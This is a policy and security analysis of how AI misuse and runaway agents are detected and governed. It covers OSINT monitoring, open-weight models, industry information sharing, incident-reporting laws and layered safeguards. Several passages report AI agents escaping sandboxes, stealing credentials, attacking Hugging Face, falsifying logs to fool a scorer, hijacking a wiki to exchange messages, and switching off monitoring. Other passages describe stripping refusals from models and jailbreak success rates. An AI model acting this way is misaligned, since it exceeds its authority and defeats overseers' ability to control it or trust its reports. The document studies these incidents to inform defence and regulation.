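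Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-based detection, so it may also have been unusually well placed to notice an attack. Even so, some quieter misuse seems to have gone unreported. OpenAI later found that its agents had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May to create content on the site, weeks before the main attack. Hugging Face did not mention this in its July disclosure.

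### Looking for escaped agents with open sources

Hugging Face relied on its own private security data, so its discovery did not come from OSINT. Bollinger and colleagues ask whether people without access to such data could detect an AI system operating outside human control. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, digital investigations and nuclear non-proliferation.

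Bollinger and colleagues use two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended, while people check its work less and less. They prioritise the second because it requires no new capabilities. They wrote that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities needed for the first.

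The study appeared on 23 June, 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face. In that incident, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes, collected credentials and used other people's computers, which matches much of the first threat model. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy the model's weights. The incident suggests that an agent can behave like the one in the study without seeking power for its own sake.

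The study identifies 12 traces that such systems might leave and rates how feasible each is to collect and how useful it would be.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
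| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other computers | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security practices | Medium | Medium |
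| Statistical patterns in the infrastructure that agents choose | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

Bollinger and colleagues select three priorities for monitors: collecting transcripts that users post, searching internet infrastructure records for unexpected connections or copies of AI systems, and comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does. They say that none of these depends on cooperation from AI companies or national security agencies.

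That is convincing only for the transcripts. The study itself rates the search for unexpected connections as low in feasibility without a regulator's access. Cloud and API companies are the ones that can observe traffic to AI models, according to the study. To compare an agent's explanations with its actions, an investigator would usually need the operator's private logs. Public domain records might reveal some suspicious infrastructure, but two of the three priorities work much better with data that outsiders do not have.

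### The Loss of Control Observatory

The method for collecting transcripts comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory searches publicly shared conversations between users and AI systems for signs of deception, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the user did not set) or other worrying behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues report that it has documented hundreds of incidents in real use. Their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, works at the think tank, so their favourable view of the observatory is not fully independent.

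If a reasonable share of the transcripts are genuine, hundreds of incidents are enough to show that users encounter such behaviour outside laboratories. Like the cases in company threat reports, the incidents don't show how common the behaviour is, because people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a normal one.

Users can also fake a transcript by editing it, or produce a misleading one by telling the model to misbehave and then leaving that instruction out. An investigator could ask for the full log, try to reproduce the behaviour or look for changes the agent made to files. The provider could settle many cases by checking its own records, but the observatory is useful because it can work without the provider's help. The tampering at OpenAI adds another difficulty, since a user could unknowingly post a transcript that the agent had falsified.

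The observatory's method would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack because the agents were working in an internal evaluation, with no customers to post their conversations. Developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so transcripts from the public are better suited to the study's second threat model than to its first.

### A complement to private monitoring

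Bollinger and colleagues conclude that OSINT is "complementary, not primary", because it cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They describe their framework as exploratory and note that nobody has validated it against a confirmed incident. The attack on Hugging Face allows a rough test. The agents left some traces in public Hugging Face datasets, which they used to pass data. But an outsider would have had to know which datasets to examine, and the agents had encrypted some of the files. The evidence that exposed the attack and identified its source came from the private records of two companies.

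That supports the study's conclusion for fast attacks on computer systems. OSINT may be more useful for slower changes, such as an institution handing more and more decisions to an agent, where official filings and user reports could accumulate over months. Observers using public material also don't need a company's permission to investigate or publish, whereas Wijk and colleagues had to accept OpenAI's terms.

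An agent that runs on its owner's hardware leaves fewer traces, because it sends no requests to a model provider and its owner may never post a transcript. It could still leave evidence on any system it attacks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible, and its detection system could have worked just as well against an agent on a private computer.

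## Models that run outside the developer's reach

Someone who runs an open-weight or stolen model on private hardware avoids the developer's classifiers, logs and bans, and the weights are no longer secret. Of the developer's safeguards, only the safety training remains, because it is part of the weights.

### How long built-in refusals last

Removing a model's refusals takes little time or skill. Journalists at the Financial Times used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). By its creator's own count, people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, though one person may download a model many times.

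Removal would matter less if it ruined the model, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 still performed most of its normal tasks after Anthropic altered it, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Attackers may not need to alter the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, but government testers at UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar weaknesses in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,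 2026).

CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak an earlier Kimi model and then told Moonshot, but had not heard back. Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but users would not have to install it.

### What developers can do before release

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their findings on 23 July, which left Moonshot four days to act on them. A longer delay would give developers time to retrain a model and to learn, through monitoring, how people misuse it.

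Zhipu also planned to restrict sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Zhipu can enforce that restriction on its own service, but not on someone else's computer unless the published version of the model lacks the ability altogether.

Developers can try to produce such a version by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can be useful to most biologists without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but one that can find and fix software flaws already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. No current approach guarantees safety, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, although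 a combination of measures could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Where misuse can still be noticed

Download platforms can see which altered models people share. Some are "abliterated", meaning someone has edited the weights to remove refusals. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 by searching for that term. These totals don't measure misuse, because many of the models may be variants of the same few and some users just dislike needless refusals. Platforms can delete listings, but they can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

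Cloud companies matter because the largest models need expensive hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. One with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a server to run it. The cloud company may then be able to identify the customer, and it can switch off the machine. But it may not know what the customer is using the model for until a victim complains. A state or a rich criminal group can also buy its own chips.

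Investigators can also look where the model's output appears. Social media companies can remove fake accounts and victims can block attacks without knowing where the model runs.

Attackers who use a hosted model give its provider another chance to notice them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sent descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini and received instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the associated assets.

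### Counting exposed servers

Some people who run their own models leave them open to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from the owner's computer by default, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. The security research group SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to find servers opened this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days.

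That total is cumulative. About 36% of the servers appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 on a single day in September 2025, which is a better guide to how many are online at once. The cumulative total may also count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses can change. But the scans covered only Ollama and could not detect servers behind a firewall.

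Almost half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or contacting other software. A stranger could use an exposed server to write spam at the owner's expense, or perhaps reach the owner's data through those tools. SentinelLABS describes these as risks but does not count how many servers attackers have hijacked.

At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety restrictions. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read the instructions only where the server revealed them. The most common models came from the older Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, so the survey provides little evidence about who runs the strongest open-weight models. Careful criminals would also keep their servers closed to outsiders, so the scans would miss them. The scans are therefore more useful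 for warning careless owners than for finding people who misuse models.

Even a warning may not reach a server's owner. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. A cloud company can disconnect a customer's exposed machine, but there may be nobody with both the authority and the means to disconnect a server in someone's home.

### Signs of AI in attack code

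An attack may contain signs that someone used AI, even if no provider has a record of the conversation. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had planned to use a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, against many targets. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, although the attacker would also have needed a valid password. Google warned the maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

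Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. The code had a tidy, textbook style and many explanatory comments. It also included an invented severity score, which is the strongest sign of AI use because a newly discovered flaw has no official score and a criminal has little reason to make one up.

These features are better evidence that AI wrote the code than that AI found the flaw. Google's evidence for the discovery is the type of mistake. The programmer had built in a faulty assumption about whom to trust, which ordinary scanning software tends to miss and AI models are good at spotting. But a skilled person can spot such mistakes too. "High confidence" is also an analyst's judgement, not a measured error rate.

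Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini and did not name another model, so the code does not show whether the model was open or closed, or who used it. Attackers can delete the comments and the invented score, and AI-styled code will look less suspicious as more honest programmers use AI. The software's maker could still repair the flaw without knowing who or what had found it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

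Defenders have more time to prepare when dangerous abilities appear in closed models long before they reach open-weight ones. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Their estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks and covered January to late May.

For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the best open model on 1 May matched the closed leader of 1 January, the lag was four months. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test favours open models, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open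 model's estimated score to be higher.

The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be even wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best closed models.

In July, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole computer networks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately. The table shows their results alongside Anthropic's later test of GLM-5.3, with the lag calculated from release months.

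| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
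| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

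In July, Kimi K3 did not match that jump. On one simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. According to Kumari, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference too small to show which is better. But closed models had improved by then. On the same benchmark, eWeek reports scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for the newer Mythos 5.

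A high score does not always reflect skill. Pogorelec (2026) is headlined *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The security company Irregular found that the model could carry out multistage attacks but also broke instructions in separate tests.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model, although the cheaper models did not always get as far. Anyone who stole the weights of a current closed model would not have to wait for open models to catch up.

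### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits for honest users. A hospital can run a model on its own computers and avoid the dispute over logs, because no patient data goes to an AI company. Nobody else can change or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

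Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after closed models blocked its requests. Zhipu says it has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

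*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that people exaggerated the danger. Some commentators had predicted disaster if criminals got hold of a model like Mythos Preview. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 such a model, but more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

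Lambert largely kept to this view at the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, but admitted that he was "nervous" about it. A month or two is a short time to judge by, because advanced intruders can go unnoticed for years. Even when a victim discovers an attack, investigators may not be able to identify which model helped, as Google's case shows. The lack of known disasters is reasonable evidence against the most extreme predictions, but weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has done little harm.

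The benefits are strongest for models whose dangerous abilities are modest or already widely available. If a model goes well beyond those, its developer can keep the weights private for a few more months and still publish them once software makers have had time to repair the flaws the model finds, but can't take the weights back after publishing them.

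## How findings pass from one defence to another

Banning an account stops one user. To protect anyone else, the investigators have to pass what they learned to the people who maintain the classifiers, the security controls and the training data, and sometimes to other companies.

### From an investigation to new safeguards

An investigation usually yields example conversations, patterns in the accounts' behaviour, and technical indicators such as network addresses, domains and stolen keys. Developers can add the conversations to a classifier's training examples. A pattern can become a search rule, as with the fixed text that Alibaba's accounts all added to their requests. Staff can use the indicators to revoke keys and recognise new accounts from the same operator. Anthropic also revises its usage policies and product safeguards in response to investigations.

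Anthropic's description of this process gives no times, but some of the cases already described have dates.

| Change | Known timing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a stolen key | Works from the next request | An intruder in the customer's systems can take the new key |
| Banning a group of accounts | Immediate | In the chikungunya case, the operator was back within days |
| Revising a classifier | About two months from Fable 5's release to its biology update | A hasty change may block honest users |
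| Repairing infrastructure | OpenAI rebuilt its software service in early July within about three days | The agents found other flaws within two days |
| Changing safety training | No published figure | The developer has to retest the whole model |

Safety training is probably the slowest defence to change, but some faults have to be corrected there. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A stronger sandbox may contain such an agent, but the next model could learn the same habit unless OpenAI changes what it rewards.

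A company that learns only from the cases it catches may also reinforce its blind spots. Suppose 100 attackers use a familiar method and 100 use a new one, and monitoring catches 50 of the first group and 2 of the second. The next classifier will have 25 times as many examples of the familiar method, although both methods are equally common. Outside tips can help correct this because they don't depend on what the classifier already recognises.

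### When the first sign comes from outside

A useful tip contains something investigators can search for, such as an unusual phrase, a network address or the time of an attack. They look for it in the platform's logs, identify the account and then search for related accounts. The tip has to arrive while the logs still exist. If a company deletes them after 30 days, a victim who reports an attack on day 45 may be too late, unless an earlier warning led the company to keep the records.

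One company's disclosure can start a search at another. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report. The review found three breaches, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude had got in through weak passwords or systems that required no login. If the review began after OpenAI's announcement, it took at most nine days. The earliest of the evaluations dated from April, so Anthropic already had the evidence but seems not to have looked for it until a competitor had a similar problem.

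In another case, researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant public wiki in German for two months, written roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to exchange messages. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, dates the incident to May and says Reuters linked it to OpenAI on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and later filed an incident report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

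The wiki case shows that outsiders can sometimes find a runaway agent's traces without access to private logs, though they would have struggled to do so in the Hugging Face attack. But it is a poor example of a tip leading to a discovery, because Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. The outside research seems to have forced OpenAI to disclose what it already knew. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, and it promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

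### What companies tell one another

The main body for sharing between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June. All of its member firms signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes what the agreement covers:

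- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of tampering with training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share information about likely attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. The forum does not say how many items they shared, how quickly, or whether any of them stopped an attack, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

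The agreement focuses on dangers specific to advanced AI, and much ordinary misuse doesn't obviously fit. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude much as a legitimate customer would. Anthropic warned other AI companies about the studio, but its report does not mention the forum. Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI are not members of the forum, which plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

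The forum's members are rivals, so competition law makes them cautious about what they share. Exchanging a jailbreak so that everyone can fix it is easy to defend, but a regulator might treat an agreement on which customers to refuse or when to release models as collusion. The forum therefore worked with members' lawyers to define what members could share, and its procedures are meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules.

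Privacy is a greater obstacle to sharing account data. A list of suspects' email addresses would help another company find the same people, but it might include innocent customers, who could then lose access at every company that uses the list because of one company's mistake. Sharing a method or a malicious domain carries less risk. Stein and colleagues warn that information about incidents could also help attackers if it reached them.

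Rivalry can also discourage companies from sharing findings. A company that reports a jailbreak reveals a weakness in its own product, while competitors get much of the benefit. It may have little commercial reason to warn a rival that someone who has been copying its model is moving on to the rival's.

Companies also exchange findings with governments. For example, OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. This kind of information sharing can prevent the next attack. A presentation published by NIST distinguishes it from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about an event within a set period, usually after the harm has occurred.

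### Legal duties

European and American laws now require some of this reporting. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must protect these models and their physical infrastructure against attack, and must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

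The EU's Code of Practice turns this into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must show that they comply in another way. Signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models, and give users and third parties a way to report them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). European regulators therefore now expect developers to use open-source intelligence.

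California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. According to Brookings, they must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models to the state, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

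New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators planned to rewrite it largely to match California's law.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California |
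| First report due | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Later reports | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Amendments optional | Not compared here |

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which would presumably include a theft of weights. California's law is much narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company whose weights were stolen might therefore have nothing to report until the theft led to harm.

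The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

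According to Mission Local, a state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, outside investigators published evidence that agents had falsified some of their logs. That evidence strengthens the case for deception, although the agents aimed the tampering at the automatic scorer and the catastrophic-risk condition would still be hard to meet. The timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, which is that the law requires a report only once a developer knows a great deal about an incident, even though the report is supposed to produce that knowledge.

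The incident reports that California requires can be brief. They include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, according to the text on CounselStack. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, but from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without company names.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

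The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. The requests asked the largest companies how they used outside testers and monitored their models after release. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

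On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and any effects in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She told journalists that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

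It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers these incidents. The law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hardwareluxx reported that a Commission official argued the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and in November Virkkunen described formal investigations only as a possible next step.

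In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, the chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law.

California's largest action so far relies on older and broader laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court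 has tested the allegations.

### Who chooses what the public learns

Companies publish their threat reports voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute lists seven that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, one to four months apart. OpenAI decided when to publish each report and which cases to include. A company can leave out an embarrassing failure or emphasise a threat that supports its view of regulation, and readers cannot tell.

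Stein and colleagues point out that voluntary cooperation with governments also has a selection bias, because the most willing companies provide the most information. Those companies may then look worse than competitors that disclose nothing. Arnold and Llerena similarly note that openness about incidents can attract more scrutiny. A mandatory minimum level of disclosure would reduce this disadvantage.

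Auditors with independent access could choose their own cases. Suppose a company completes 1,000 misuse investigations a year and publishes 20. An auditor who read 100 at random could estimate how common each kind of case was among all 1,000. If state-backed groups were behind 10% of the 1,000, the sample would usually contain between 4 and 16 such cases. The auditor could also check whether the published cases were typical and how long the company took to act. To estimate how much misuse the company had missed, the auditor would need to search the raw logs or compare them with reports from victims.

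Access on the company's terms is less useful. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of data, which left out the warning signs in May. Bonta's office has had difficulty getting information even with subpoenas. Its complaint says OpenAI answered them mostly with public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing, but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

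California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required leading AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year. SB 53 dropped the requirement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims, but it also calls for stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reports. Some of the paper's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.

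Giving a regulator copies of the logs would raise the same privacy and security concerns as storing them. An auditor could instead work inside the company's systems, read only a random sample and take away only statistics. The company should not choose the sample or pay an auditor it can dismiss for an unwelcome finding.

The records also have to be reliable. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An auditor therefore could not rely on the company's logs alone.

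## Do the defences protect better together?

In engineering, defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), similar ideas guide safety work on nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. The usual argument is that if each layer misses few attacks, hardly any will get past them all. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

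For safety training, monitoring, OSINT and information security, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Each defence covers harm that the others miss.
2. The defences do not all fail for the same reason.
3. Findings arrive in time to limit the harm.
4. The defences stop attackers and do not merely move them elsewhere.

### What each defence covers

The table compares the defences on the four routes past safety training, with stolen access and copied weights in separate rows. "Prevents" means a defence can stop some of the harm, "detects" means it can reveal some of it, and "misses" means it normally does neither.

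| Route | Safety training | Monitoring | OSINT | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Prevents | Prevents and detects | Detects, if the method or output is public | Misses |
| Harmful plan split into innocent requests | Misses | Detects, if the company can link the requests | Detects, if the results are public | Misses |
| Stolen key or account | Misses | Detects | Detects, if the key is public | Prevents |
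| Stolen or published weights | Prevents, until someone removes the refusals | Misses | Detects, if the output is public | Prevents theft, but not misuse of published weights |
| Agent acting beyond its authority | Prevents | Detects | Detects, if the agent leaves public traces | Prevents and detects |

No defence prevents harm on every route. OSINT can detect something on all of them, but only when there are public traces. This supports the first premise, but some routes are poorly covered. Nothing reliably prevents a harmful plan that someone has split into innocent requests, and once a thief has removed a stolen model's refusals, only OSINT is left. The only case where all four defences contribute is an agent that exceeds its authority, and OSINT adds little there.

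One case in Anthropic's September report involved three of the defences. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude produce daily material for a local radio station, in coordination with Russian state media. Claude's training blocked the worst request, which was to name real people as militants in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The user switched to anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic found the account only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that had traced the station's funding to the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic then closed the account, which only it could do, and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

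Monitoring can also reveal an operation before the public notices it. Anthropic found an account writing for about 70 invented news websites and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent, but shared infrastructure linked them to one operator. Anthropic says it banned the account before the network had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, so the lack of readers may be due as much to the articles themselves as to the ban. Anthropic also says that it can't see what an influence operation does after it goes live, and that it then relies on open-source research and other companies' data.

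### When defences fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past four layers, each of which misses 30% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, about 0.8% of attacks (0.3⁴) get past all four.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks share some feature that defeats all four layers. Each layer still misses 30% overall, so it must miss a smaller share, *q*, of the other attacks:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.30, so q ≈ 0.263

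share that gets past all four = 0.05 + 0.95q⁴ ≈ 0.055

About 5.5% of attacks now succeed, nearly seven times as many as before, although testing any single layer would give the same result as before. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 5.1%. Halving the share of attacks affected by the shared cause, to 2.5%, would lower it to 3.1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company may gain more by removing a shared weakness than by adding another layer.

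Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two layers that face the same attack:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the layers' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each miss 30% would together miss 9% if their failures were independent and 19.5% if the correlation were 0.5. The second layer still helps in the correlated case, but much less than it would if the failures were independent. In the four-layer example, the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.12. A company that tested them in pairs might conclude that they were nearly independent and badly underestimate how often all four fail.

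In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much the failures of different checks on AI agents overlap. These checks examine an agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
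|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The AI judges were language models, while the rules looked for patterns in the text, so it makes sense that the mixed pair had fewer failures in common. But only seven actions got past the mixed pair, and Yang did not establish that the pair's failures were independent. The study also had no attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one set, which covered an area the rules were not written for.

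Yang also found that a check's score on its own did not predict how much it added to the whole system. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed.

All these checks do the same kind of job, so the results can't be applied directly to defences as different as OSINT and hardware security. Those defences probably have less in common, but several causes could still defeat more than one of them:

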